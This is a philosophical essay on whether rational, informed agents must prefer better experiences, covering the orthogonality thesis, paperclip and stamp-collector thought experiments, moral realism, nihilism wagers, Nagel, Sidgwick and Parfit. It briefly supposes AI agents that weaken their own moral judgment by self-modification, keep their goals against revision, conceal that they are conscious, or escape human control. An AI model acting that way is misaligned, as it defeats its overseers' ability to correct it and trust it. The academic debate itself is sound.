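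The habit of acting on one's conclusions might still spread from making tools to ethics. In a later post, the writer describes an agent that several forces push towards different actions, including habits, emotions and its own judgment of what is worth doing. The agent takes the action with the strongest total push. Suppose it can either relieve someone's pain or finish its work. Habit pushes towards relieving the pain with strength 1 and towards finishing the work with strength 4, while judgment pushes with strengths 3 and 1. The totals are 4 and 5, so the agent finishes its work.

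The writer expects that such an agent will eventually reflect on these forces and conclude that judgment should have more influence. If it can modify itself, it needs to act on this conclusion only once. If it doubles the strength of its judgment, the totals become 1 + 6 = 7 and 4 + 2 = 6, so it relieves the pain.

This is the most plausible part of the argument, because it requires only that moral judgment sometimes outweighs an agent's other motives. But the argument would work just as well for any other motive that can guide planning. An agent with a strong standing goal, such as making paperclips, might use a moment when that goal outweighed its moral judgment to reduce the judgment's future influence.

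### The paperclip maximiser, the stamp collector and the unmoved agent

The writer tests his argument on a conscious machine that wants only to make paperclips. He thinks the machine must lack some knowledge. It may not know enough about valence and other minds, or it may not know that it could be wrong about paperclips. It may also not know how to change its future behaviour. If it knew all of this, he predicts, it would conclude that conscious experience matters most and stop maximising paperclips, even if it still liked them very much.

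We can imagine two versions of this machine. The first believes that paperclips matter more than agony and acts accordingly. Its preferences match its judgments, so it satisfies premise 4. If anything is wrong with it, it has missed a reason, so this case tests premise 3. The second version believes that agony matters more but makes paperclips anyway. Premise 4 implies that this machine is irrational, but not that it will stop making paperclips.

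One reader replied by describing a simpler machine, a stamp collector connected to the internet. It has a perfectly accurate model of reality. It calculates how many stamps each possible sequence of outputs would yield, and produces the sequence that yields the most. The reader stipulates that it knows every fact, including the moral facts and the fact that stamps are not very important. It also knows how to modify itself, but it knows how many stamps each modification would yield.

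The writer answered that his argument was only about conscious agents, and that knowledge didn't seem to affect the stamp-collecting machine's behaviour as it affects theirs. He doubted whether the machine could be said to consider anything important. He thought that if somebody made it conscious, it would begin to ask whether collecting stamps was worth doing. He added that a conscious collector might never tell anyone it was conscious, since it would do so only if that produced the most stamps.

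He is right that a collector that has never felt anything isn't fully informed in the sense that the other-things-equal claim requires. But making it conscious would not by itself change how it chooses. Suppose it has felt agony, remembers it, and knows that agony is a reason for preference. It still ranks outcomes A and B by the number of stamps in them, and is indifferent if the numbers are equal. Its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with expected stamps as its utility.

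Whether the collector violates premise 4 depends on what it takes to recognise a reason. If it takes only a true belief that something is a reason, the collector recognises one and ignores it. The defender can call this irrational, but has to explain why the collector should care about being irrational in this sense. If recognising a reason includes being disposed to follow it, the collector doesn't recognise any reasons of this kind. Premise 4 is then trivially true, but premise 3 becomes much harder to defend, because the collector knows what agony is like and still fails to recognise the reason.

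The writer himself describes an agent that sees some things as more important than others, and whose reasoning could in principle affect its actions, but which never acts on what it sees. He suggests calling it perfectly irrational, but wonders whether things could really seem important to it the way they do to us. The consciousness device can't help, because in this case the agent's sense of importance is the same as other agents' and only its behaviour differs.

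In the later version of his argument, he excludes this kind of agent and predicts only what other kinds would do. This makes the prediction more plausible, but it doesn't answer Hume, because Hume's man is the excluded kind of agent, at least when he prefers his lesser good.

### The orthogonality thesis

The stamp collector illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, and his examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever.

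Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. For instance, a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Parfit may be right that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, but someone with this indifference could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom also argued that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully comprehends them, because a superb planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to comprehend them.

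The thesis resembles Hume's position, as *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* also notes, but it is narrower, because it concerns intelligence and final goals where Hume discussed reason and morality. Bostrom thought that Hume's view of motivation would support the thesis, and gave three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume were wrong:

- An agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation that its beliefs produced.
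- Even very high intelligence might not lead an agent to the beliefs that motivate.
- It might be possible to build a very intelligent system so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't contradict the other-things-equal claim, because a defender of the claim can accept that a brilliant planner might prefer outcome B and say that such a planner would be irrational or badly informed. Refuting the thesis wouldn't establish the claim, since intelligent agents might all come to dislike suffering for reasons unrelated to rationality.

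Philosophers and AI researchers have stated the orthogonality thesis in stronger and weaker forms. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, describes a strong form on which creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than computing that goal. He imagines an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, which shows that planning to make paperclips takes no unusual kind of intelligence. But we would want the paperclips only for the money, so the example doesn't show that a mind could want them for their own sake.

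*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes versions of the orthogonality thesis by the agent's environment. On the strong version, more or less any intelligence and goal are compatible in every environment, whereas the weak version requires only that some environment allows the combination. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that such agents are possible from stronger claims that people use to argue that hostile AI is likely. The other-things-equal claim covers every fully informed rational agent, so a single possible one that preferred B would refute it, however unlikely anyone was to build it. But the orthogonality thesis guarantees only that an agent with that preference could be intelligent, not that it could be rational and fully informed.

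### Could intelligence lead an agent to better goals?

One blogger argues against the thesis from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true:

1. If moral realism is true, some things are objectively worth pursuing.
2. A mind vastly more intelligent than any human would discover this, as it would discover truths of mathematics and logic.
3. If it were really rational, it would then pursue those things.
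4. So it would not go on making paperclips.

He thinks moral realism is about 85 per cent likely, but after considering objections he gives the orthogonality thesis about an even chance. He accepts that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but says we can also imagine a brilliant mind that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it denies. We would still expect a mind that reasoned well in general to accept evolution. He also points out that natural selection shaped people to have children, yet people reflect on their inherited desires and sometimes reject them.

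The comparison with mathematics supports step 2 to some extent. A machine clever enough to take over the world could hardly be ignorant of calculus. But someone who makes a mistake in calculus will eventually run into a contradiction or a failed prediction, while someone who values only paperclips may not. A commenter on the blog post compared the possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each perfectly coherent. Reasoning leads a thinker to a nearby centre, but the thinker can't tell from inside the web which centre contains the moral truths. The blogger replied that reasoning can also grasp new truths directly. If it can, a thinker might escape from the wrong centre, but the blogger had no independent way to show that moral reasoning works like this.

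Step 3 restates premise 4. The blogger defends it with the case of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He thinks that a fully rational man would stop being indifferent once he saw that the day made no difference. This may be right, but the blogger is using "rational" in the demanding sense that Bostrom set aside.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig also rejects the thesis, arguing that a superintelligence will pursue a goal that makes sense given how it understands the world and itself. If there are objective facts about what to pursue, he expects it to find them and set its goals accordingly. If values instead come from evolution, he thinks the machine's own evolution may give it values quite different from ours. If all values are arbitrary, it may pick a goal arbitrarily, or decide that nothing matters and do nothing. Only the first of these possibilities supports the claim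 about hedonic value.

Müller and Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), raise a related difficulty for the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. The argument has two premises, that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that these premises don't fit together, because the first requires general intelligence and the second only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. A generally intelligent machine could also think about ethics, and they ask why it would not consider whether its goal was worth having.

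Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies to Müller and Cannon by considering four possibilities they raised. A superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but unwilling. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but never act on the revision. He rules out the first because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever thinking people can do. He rules out the last because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, although nobody knows how often, and would rarely or never revise them.

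Häggström argues that the machine needs some standard to judge a new goal by. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It still has its old goal, so it judges the change by how many paperclips would result, and usually keeps that goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would have had a different goal all along, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim.

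He allows one kind of exception. Suppose a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser changes its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

Häggström also considers a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at Go. Müller and Cannon had asked why it could work out that robbing a bank would help it to win, but not that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström answers that intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, so a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means "fewer games won", then killing everyone has zero utility when the number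 of wins stays the same, and the machine is right not to believe that its utility is negative.

This settles the matter only if "better" and "worse" refer to the agent's own goal. In that case premise 4 is trivially true, because any agent prefers what serves its goal. Häggström also considers other meanings. "Negative utility" might refer to the world's total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could then accept that killing everyone would reduce that total, an ordinary fact it has no motive to deny, and still want only to win at Go. If "better" instead means that any agent has a reason to prefer something, it is still an open question whether recognising that reason must change an agent's preferences. Häggström's mechanism explains how an agent could recognise the reason and keep its preferences, but it doesn't show that such an agent would be rational.

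Recent work is similarly divided. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a cautious form of the thesis, that great skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, including the objective moral good. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes intelligence, which is optimising for a given goal, from wisdom, which is questioning whether that goal is worth optimising for. The distinction is useful, but a critic such as Totschnig would deny that a very intelligent agent could fail to question its goals.

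*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats an absolute separation between intelligence and values as highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to have values, but values that serve an organism's survival need not include concern for how others feel. The argument also leaves open whether intelligence and values could be separate in a mind with a different origin.

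*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses empirical data to challenge the thesis. It tests AI models on dilemmas from science fiction and concludes that systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which makes a paperclip disaster unlikely. Similarly, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites evidence that language models have a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit badly specified instructions. But these models learned from human writing, so they can't show what every intelligent mind would value. A model could also understand morality without preferring what it recommends.

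*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. It also predicts that, in that case, a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values whatever its designers wanted. But it points out that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that they deserve praise and blame only because they can. If an agent can break a moral law that it knows, knowing the law doesn't guarantee compliance, unless only agents that comply count as genuine moral agents.

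### A wager against nihilism

An agent might know that the happy world feels better than the depressed one and still suspect that nothing matters. The forum writer answers this doubt at step 6 of his argument with a wager. By preferring the happy world, the agent loses nothing of importance if nothing matters and gains a great deal if well-being does matter.

Suppose the happy world contains 200 more units of hedonic value than the depressed one. The agent is 99 per cent confident that nothing matters, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to the view that hedonic value does. The expected difference in value between the worlds is

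(0.99 × 0) + (0.01 × 200) = 2.

The happy world comes out ahead, even though the agent is nearly certain that neither world is better.

But the agent might also consider a reversed view, on which suffering is good and happiness is bad. If it gives this view a credence of 0.01 too, and nihilism 0.98, the expected difference becomes

(0.98 × 0) + (0.01 × 200) + (0.01 × −200) = 0.

If the agent has credence p in the ordinary view and q in the reversed one, the expected difference is 200 × (p − q). For example, if p is 0.01 and q is 0.004, the difference is 1.2. The wager therefore favours the happy world only if the agent finds the ordinary view more credible than the reversed one.

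The writer thinks that any agent that has felt pleasure and pain will agree. The ordinary view rests on the fact that good experiences feel better, and it makes little sense to use the same fact to argue for more suffering. This reasoning seems right to most people, but it assumes that how an experience feels is at least some evidence about what to prefer, which is a weak form of premise 3. A nihilist who thinks evolution alone explains what we find plausible here could set p equal to q.

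The defender might answer that p needs to be only slightly higher than q. But if the difference is very small, other views can easily change the result. If the agent has a credence of one in a million that a certain stamp is worth a billion units, the stamp has an expected value of 1,000 units, far more than the 2 units from the first calculation. It is also unclear what makes a unit on one view equal to a unit on another. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem can't supply a common unit, since it leaves the zero and unit of each utility function arbitrary.

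All these calculations give nihilism a value of 0, as though the two worlds were equally good if nothing mattered. But a nihilist may mean that the worlds have no value at all, and that calling them equally good is as mistaken as calling one better. Similarly, a teacher whose pupil misses an exam can enter a mark of 0 or leave the space blank, and the pupil's average will depend on which she does.

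If the agent leaves the value under nihilism blank, it could calculate using only the views on which something matters. With no reversed view, the expected difference is then 200 instead of 2. Or it could treat a sum with a missing term as undefined, in which case the wager doesn't support either option. The first approach seems sensible if the agent is trying to do whatever matters, since nihilism provides no guidance about that. The second seems at least as natural for an agent without that aim.

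A paperclip maximiser has no such aim. If the happy and depressed worlds each contain 1,000 paperclips, they have equal utility for this agent, whether its credence that well-being matters is 0.01 or 0.99. It can work out that one world has a higher expected moral value, but moral value doesn't appear in its utility function. To be moved by the wager, it would already have to prefer doing what matters, if anything does. The wager therefore relies on premise 4, applied to reasons that the agent thinks it might have.

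The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to show that the agent does have a reason to accept such a wager. His argument, in *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*, is roughly this:

1. Moral realism might be true, and we know some of the things that we would have reason to do if it were.
2. If we might have a reason to do something, that possibility is itself a reason to do it.
3. This second reason doesn't depend on what we want.
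4. So we have at least one objective reason, and nihilism is false.

Step 2 is plausible in ordinary life. A driver who thinks there might be a child behind her car has a reason to check before she reverses. But she has that reason because an injured child would be bad. A nihilist thinks that nobody has any reasons, and so has to reject step 2. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the agent has a reason, not that its preferences will follow that reason.

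Elizabeth O'Neill defends a similar wager in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*. She proposes that all biological agents capable of representing value share a psychological mechanism. When they believe they have only two options, one that might have value and one that could not, this mechanism disposes them to take the first. She thinks that a sceptic who keeps the wager in mind for long enough without distraction will therefore acquire some motivation to accept it.

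This may well be true of people, but it is an empirical claim about how biological minds happen to work. Hume could agree with it, since a disposition to favour whatever might have value is the kind of thing he called a calm passion. An artificial agent might lack that disposition. The stamp collector could keep the wager in mind indefinitely, agree that the expected difference was 2, and still go on collecting stamps.

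## Whether the claim extends to other people's experience

Premise 5 is that the argument holds no matter who has the experience. If this premise is true, the surgeon has a reason to prefer outcome A even though he won't feel his patient's pain and, we can suppose, will never be worse off because of it.

### Jane and the cow

Pearce's argument with other members of LessWrong began with an example in *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which the LessWrong user crazy88 co-wrote. In the example, a woman called Jane is ordering dinner at a new restaurant. Monkfish would be excellent if the chef is good and terrible if he isn't, while almost any chef can make an edible hamburger. Jane will do better with the hamburger than with no main course whatever the chef is like, so it would be irrational for her to go hungry. The outcomes describe only Jane's dinner.

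In comments collected in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?*, Pearce called Jane irrational because she discounted the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He thought a rational agent would take a God's-eye view and weigh every perspective impartially.

Other participants objected that he was redefining the word. Yudkowsky said decision theory doesn't exclude concern for others, because it takes whatever utility function an agent has and finds the actions with the highest expected utility. A perfectly altruistic agent would use mostly the same methods as Jane, so adding altruism to the definition would make it cover fewer agents without telling us anything new about how they think.

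Pearce accepted that most English speakers and economists would use the word as his critics did. But he thought that Jane was also making a mistake about the world. His argument was roughly this:

1. Each of us experiences a world that seems to be centred on our own body, here and now.
2. This makes our own preferences seem more important than anyone else's, and natural selection favoured creatures that felt this way.
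3. But science describes a world that has no centre.
4. So someone who gives her own preferences extra weight is acting on an illusion.

Jane feels her own desire for a burger directly but has only a dim idea of the cow's terror. Pearce thinks she wrongly concludes from this that the terror matters less than her desire.

This is a good criticism of some egoists. If Jane believes that the cow's terror is mild because she can't feel it, she is making a mistake that a fully informed agent would not make. But as one critic pointed out, egoists know that other minds exist and just care more about themselves. Jane could accept a complete description of the world, including the strength of the cow's preference, and still order the burger. Hume would add that her preference can't be an illusion because it doesn't represent anything.

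Another participant imagined "Cow Satan", who has gone through a virtual slaughter, has studied the subject for centuries, and still gives the cow's preference no weight. Pearce thought such a being was impossible. He asked why people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel the touches they see on other people's bodies, don't harm each other. But they have a selfish reason not to, since they would feel the blow themselves, whereas Cow Satan only remembers the pain.

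Pearce's conclusion that Jane should not order the burger also requires more than premise 5, which is only that the cow's suffering gives her a reason. He has to compare the two preferences and assume that the stronger should win, which is closer to the total claim.

### The two buttons

The forum writer who argued that knowledge makes conscious agents moral uses two imaginary choices to extend the argument from an agent's own suffering to other people's. In one, you learn that you will soon suffer a great deal unless you press a button. You can think about it for as long as you like without feeling afraid, and you know you would not find the suffering worthwhile afterwards.

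In the other case, the suffering would be a stranger's. You would not feel guilty if you didn't press the button, and neither empathy nor sadism would affect how you feel. Nobody would punish or reward you.

The writer hopes his readers would press both buttons. Nobody is in pain while you decide, so he thinks you press each button because you have reasoned about the situation, and that the reasoning is basically the same for both. He infers that extreme suffering seems important whoever has it, though he says the example doesn't prove anything.

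The second case excludes one selfish explanation. Someone who presses the button when she has no guilt to avoid isn't doing it to spare her own feelings, so she must want the stranger not to suffer.

But she can want this even if reason doesn't require it. The example removes certain feelings, not the preferences that people bring to it. Removing your fear in the first case leaves your preference not to suffer, and removing empathy in the second may likewise leave a settled concern for strangers, which Hume would call a calm passion. Readers also have empathy when they predict what they would do without it, which makes their answers less reliable.

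Someone who presses only the first button is not obviously inconsistent either. The cases differ in who will suffer, and premise 5 is about whether that difference matters.

The writer doesn't think people who behave cruelly are counterexamples, because they know so little of what others have felt. He asks whether the most immoral person we can think of would behave the same after a week of the worst experiences humans have ever had. Many such people would probably change. But as with the surgeon who used the consciousness device on hundreds of patients, this would not show that the change was rational.

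### Nagel's argument from prudence

Pearce also compared Jane to somebody who steals from her own pension fund. A young woman can't feel what she will want in old age any more than she can feel what a cow wants, yet most of us would call her irrational if she ignored her future wants. One critic answered that treating a person as a single agent over time isn't arbitrary, because people can make enforceable contracts, and agents that can do this tend to outcompete those that can't. Pearce replied that slave-owners could have used similar reasoning to leave their slaves' preferences out of decision theory.

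Nagel (1970), in *The Possibility of Altruism*, used a similar comparison to argue that reason requires altruism, by which he didn't mean heroic self-sacrifice. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, his examples included telling someone that he has a flat tyre or a wasp on his hamburger. Piper's chapter *Nagel's Internalism* gives Nagel's definition of pure altruism, in which another person's interest influences what someone does simply because that interest is itself a reason to act.

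We can set out Nagel's argument like this:

1. A person's future interests give her reasons now, whether or not she now has a desire to promote them.
2. To deny this, she would have to treat her future self as less real than her present self.
3. She is also one person among others who are equally real.
4. So she must be able to make the same judgments about herself from an impersonal point of view, without using the fact that she is the person concerned, as she makes from her own.
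5. When she judges from her own point of view that she has a reason to end her pain, she accepts a justification for ending it. She must therefore accept this justification from the impersonal point of view too.
6. So her pain gives everyone a reason to want it to end, and other people's pain gives her a reason in the same way.

The patient illustrates step 1. The day before her operation, she has a reason to ask for an anaesthetic that works, even though she isn't in pain yet. If she cared only about reasons that apply now, she would have no reason to prepare for the operation, or to regret afterwards that she hadn't prepared.

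Nagel thought that anyone who rejected the argument was a practical solipsist. Unlike an ordinary solipsist, a practical solipsist believes that other people have minds, but he can't make the same judgments about what to do from the impersonal point of view as from his own. Christine Korsgaard explains Nagel's central idea as a move from "good for me" to "good absolutely". If it is good for me to have something, I must also think it good absolutely that I have it.

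An egoist can resist the argument at step 5. He can judge impersonally that everyone has a reason to end their own pain. This judgment doesn't mention him and treats him and the patient alike. He accepts that she is justified in ending her pain, but not that he has a reason to end it for her. Nagel needs to show that this judgment leaves out something the egoist accepts in his own case. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* also questions whether Nagel can explain why practical solipsism is a real condition, and not just a way of speaking that people can avoid by rewording their principles.

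Thomas, in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, says that Nicholas Sturgeon refuted Nagel's argument so decisively in 1974 that Nagel abandoned it. Thomas tries to revive it by revising the impersonal standpoint, arguing that each mind has its own sense of self and that a complete, objective account would include the facts about every mind. But an egoist can apparently accept all these facts too. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of this kind must fail.

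### Sidgwick's dualism

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874; seventh edition 1907), Henry Sidgwick defended a principle of rational benevolence, which requires each person to aim at the greatest total happiness, whoever has it. But he also found it reasonable for each person to aim at his own greatest happiness, and he could not show that either principle should take priority when they conflict.

Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason. It upset him so much, according to Skelton's *On Henry Sidgwick's "My Station and Its Duties"*, that he reportedly told a friend that the first word of his book was "Ethics" and the last was "failure".

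Suppose the surgeon can spare his patient a pain of −10 only by accepting a pain of −4 himself. He should accept according to the principle of benevolence but refuse according to the principle of self-interest. If the two principles are equally rational, he can refuse without being irrational, so the total claim is false.

The dualism's implications for the other-things-equal claim are less clear, because the surgeon then loses nothing by sparing the patient. He has no self-interested reason to prefer either outcome, and benevolence favours A. He must therefore prefer A if a rational agent has to accept both principles, but he can be indifferent if a rational agent may follow self-interest alone. Sidgwick described benevolence as an axiom, which suggests that agents must accept it, but he saw no way to prove this to an egoist.

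Sidgwick's explanation was that "the distinction between any one individual and any other is real and fundamental". He didn't see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not also be fundamental in deciding what it is rational for a person to aim at. Shaver (2020) argues in *Sidgwick's Distinction Passage* that Sidgwick was claiming only that there are separate individuals, which egoism presupposes, and that he had in mind Schopenhauer, who denied that there are. On this interpretation the passage supports egoism much less, because an impartial surgeon can know that he and his patient are different people and still care equally about both.

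### Persons and times

Sidgwick also saw that if a utilitarian has to explain why anyone should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, an egoist has to explain why anyone should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit turned this into an objection to the self-interest theory, on which each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for ourselves over our whole lives.

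Parfit compared three views on whether an agent may give special weight to himself and to the present. Impartial benevolence forbids both. The self-interest theory allows him to favour himself but not the present. The present-aim theory allows both, because it bases his reasons on what he wants or values now.

The self-interest theorist faces objections from two sides. If a utilitarian asks why he ignores other people's interests, he can reply that he is asking what it is rational for *him* to do. But a present-aim theorist can similarly tell the self-interest theorist that he is asking what it is rational for him to do *now*. Parfit thought that "I" and "now" work alike, since one picks out a person and the other a time from the point of view of whoever is deciding, and that it would be arbitrary to let reasons depend on one and not the other. *Incompletely relative rationality* (2005) concludes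 that whatever we say to somebody who doesn't care about his own future will probably apply to somebody who doesn't care about other people.

This is a serious problem for an egoist who saves for his old age and thinks that everyone must. He can avoid it by becoming impartial, as a defender of premise 5 would hope, or by no longer insisting that rational people must care about their own futures. Parfit himself did not conclude that rationality requires impartiality. *Parfit's P* notes that he preferred a critical version of the present-aim theory. On this version, some desires can be irrational and others rationally required, but whether concern for strangers is required is a further question.

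Robert Adams (1989) doubted that the egoist needs to give an argument. People who find the self-interest theory plausible already think that the difference between persons matters in a way that the difference between times doesn't. Parfit gave pain a rational importance that he presumably would not give to the smell of eucalyptus, and he offered no argument for that either. If Adams is right, both sides rely on intuition. An egoist could still find his own intuition less convincing after noticing how similar the two cases are.

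Parfit also gave a reason to doubt that we are, or should be, neutral between times. He imagined waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had already had his operation. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. Most people in his position would hope they had suffered the ten hours yesterday, even though that means more pain in total, and most would not consider this hope irrational.

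Our inability to change the past doesn't seem to explain why we care less about a pain once it is over. A prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon can't change that either, but he will still be greatly relieved when it is over. If it is reasonable to care less about a pain because it is past, an argument for impartiality can't simply assume that the timing of a pain never matters.

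The case is also a problem for the total claim. If the total includes past experiences, a rational patient would have to hope that the hour of pain was still to come. The other-things-equal claim doesn't require this, because the two possibilities differ in when the pain occurs as well as how much there is.

### What the egoist and the impartial agent disagree about

Two surgeons who have used the consciousness device could know what the patient's pain is like and remember it equally well. They could agree that it would feel as bad to her as it would to them, that she is as real as they are, and that she has a reason to want outcome A. One could still prefer A while the other, an egoist, is indifferent.

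The egoist hasn't missed any fact about how the experiences feel. He would prefer A if he were the patient, and he expects the other surgeon to feel the same about her own operations. Telling him more about the pain, or letting him use the device again, would not teach him anything that the other surgeon knows and he doesn't.

To extend the claim to other people's experience, we need the further premise that if the way an experience feels gives the person having it a reason to prefer that it feel better, it gives everyone else such a reason too. Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it is a reason for everyone, and agent-relative if it may be a reason only for a particular person. The egoist thinks reasons based on hedonic value are agent-relative.

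Whether an egoist must accept that he has a reason to prevent other people's pain depends partly on what people learn from their own. If they learn that pain is bad, without qualification, it is hard to see why only the person feeling it should have a reason to prevent it. But if they learn only that their pain is bad for them, the egoist can agree that another person's pain is bad for that person and ask why it concerns him. Experience doesn't clearly decide between these descriptions, since people feel only their own pain.

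Pearce and the forum writer accept something like the further premise. Nagel still accepted it for pain after he abandoned his 1970 argument, although he came to think that some other reasons are agent-relative. Sidgwick accepted a principle that implies it, along with the principle of self-interest. Egoists reject it. Williams would say that the patient's pain gives the surgeon a reason only if the surgeon's existing motivations could lead him to care about it.

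As Rachels points out, egoism implies that if you were about to torture someone, his suffering would not in itself give you any reason to stop. Most people find this much harder to believe than premise 5. This is a good reason to think egoism is false, but it doesn't show that egoists are inconsistent or ignorant of what torture feels like.

A defender of the other-things-equal claim doesn't need complete impartiality. If the surgeon gives his patient's pain one hundredth of the weight he gives his own, a pain of −10 for her counts as −0.1 in his ranking, and he still prefers A when it is no worse for him. The total claim would also require him to accept a pain of −4 to spare her, which he would not do.

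## How the claim can be stated in expected-utility theory

A surgeon who gives his patient's pain a small fraction of the weight he gives his own can satisfy the other-things-equal claim and still violate the total claim. To state exactly how the claims differ in expected-utility theory, we can write each outcome as a pair (h, r), where h is its hedonic value and r is everything else an agent might care about. In the operation case, A is (0, r) and B is (−10, r), with the same r. An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms then has a utility u(h, r) for each pair.

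### Why the axioms leave the claim open

Suppose an agent satisfies the axioms and prefers A to B. Now imagine a reversed agent, which ranks any option Y at least as high as X exactly when the original agent ranks X at least as high as Y. It prefers B to A, and it satisfies the axioms too:

1. Completeness: the original agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Reversal turns each preference round and leaves each indifference alone, so the reversed agent can also compare any two options.
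2. Transitivity: suppose the reversed agent ranks Y at least as high as X, and Z at least as high as Y. Then the original agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, so it ranks X at least as high as Z. The reversed agent therefore ranks Z at least as high as X.
3. Continuity: an option that stands between two others still stands between them when the ranking is upside down. Any lottery that the original agent ranked level with it is still level with it.
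4. Independence: suppose the reversed agent ranks Y at least as high as X. Then the original agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and still does so when each becomes one prize in a lottery, at the same odds and with the same alternative prize. The reversed agent therefore ranks the lottery containing Y at least as high as the lottery containing X.

The reversed agent's utility function is −u. For any lottery, the expected value of −u is Σ p × (−u) = −Σ p × u, so the lottery with the highest expected u has the lowest expected −u. For example, if the original agent has u = h, the reversed agent would rather give the patient an even chance of 0 or −10 than a certain −4, because the expected value of −h is 5 for the gamble and 4 for the certain −4.

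The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so u and 3u + 7 describe the same agent. But multiplying u by −1 reverses every strict preference, so the reversed agent has different preferences from the original.

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies the axioms. It can compare any two options, since it is indifferent between them, and it satisfies Transitivity, Independence and Continuity because it is indifferent between all lotteries. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out in an exercise that von Neumann's method of finding a utility function doesn't work for this agent, because the method starts with two outcomes of which the agent prefers one. But the agent still has a utility function, which assigns the same number, such as 5, to every outcome.

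We can assign numbers to outcomes however we like, and an agent that ranks lotteries by the expected number will satisfy the axioms. The axioms therefore don't imply any ranking of A and B, so the claim about hedonic value must be an additional condition.

This is not in itself an objection to the claim, because expected-utility theory doesn't imply that every utility function is reasonable. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone whose abusive partner manipulates her into degrading herself. Her actions may fit her strong desire to please him, but we can still say that she should have different desires. Similarly, a defender of the claim can accept that an agent with utility −h chooses well given its utilities, but say that the utilities are at fault. However, the defender can't derive the claim from the axioms. Premise 4 may be a requirement of coherence, but it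 concerns how preferences fit with judgments about reasons, and the axioms don't mention such judgments.

### The three claims as conditions on utility

The non-indifference claim is that u(h, r) ≠ u(h′, r′) for at least two outcomes with h ≠ h′. If every combination of h and r is possible, this is a weak claim about hedonic value, because it excludes only agents that are indifferent to everything. Suppose an agent is indifferent between any two outcomes that differ in h. Then it is indifferent between (0, ten stamps) and (−10, no stamps), and between (0, no stamps) and (−10, no stamps). By Transitivity, it is also indifferent between (0, ten stamps) and (0, no stamps). The same argument works for any other pair of outcomes with the same h, so u is constant.

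This makes the claim almost the same as P5, the fifth postulate in Savage's theory, which he needed to infer agents' beliefs from their preferences. Suppose an agent prefers £10 to nothing, and would rather get the £10 if it rains than if it snows. Savage concludes that the agent thinks rain is more likely than snow. This inference works only if the agent prefers one prize to another. An agent that was indifferent to everything would be indifferent between the two bets even if it was certain of rain.

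P5 is therefore a condition for measuring beliefs, and it doesn't show that an agent without preferences has made a mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't need it because the probabilities in their lotteries are given.

A more demanding version of the non-indifference claim requires that, for at least one fixed r, changing h changes u. The stamp collector violates this condition because its utility depends only on r, but the reversed agent satisfies it.

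The other-things-equal claim is that for every r, if h > h′, then u(h, r) > u(h′, r). In other words, u strictly increases in h whenever everything else stays fixed. This excludes the constant agent, the stamp collector and the agent with utility −h. Together with the axioms, it also settles some choices under risk. Suppose one anaesthetic leaves the patient at 0 with probability 0.9 and at −10 otherwise, and another does so with probability 0.8, with r the same throughout. The difference in expected utility is

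(0.9 − 0.8) × [u(0, r) − u(−10, r)],

which is positive for any agent that satisfies the claim, however much or little it cares about pain.

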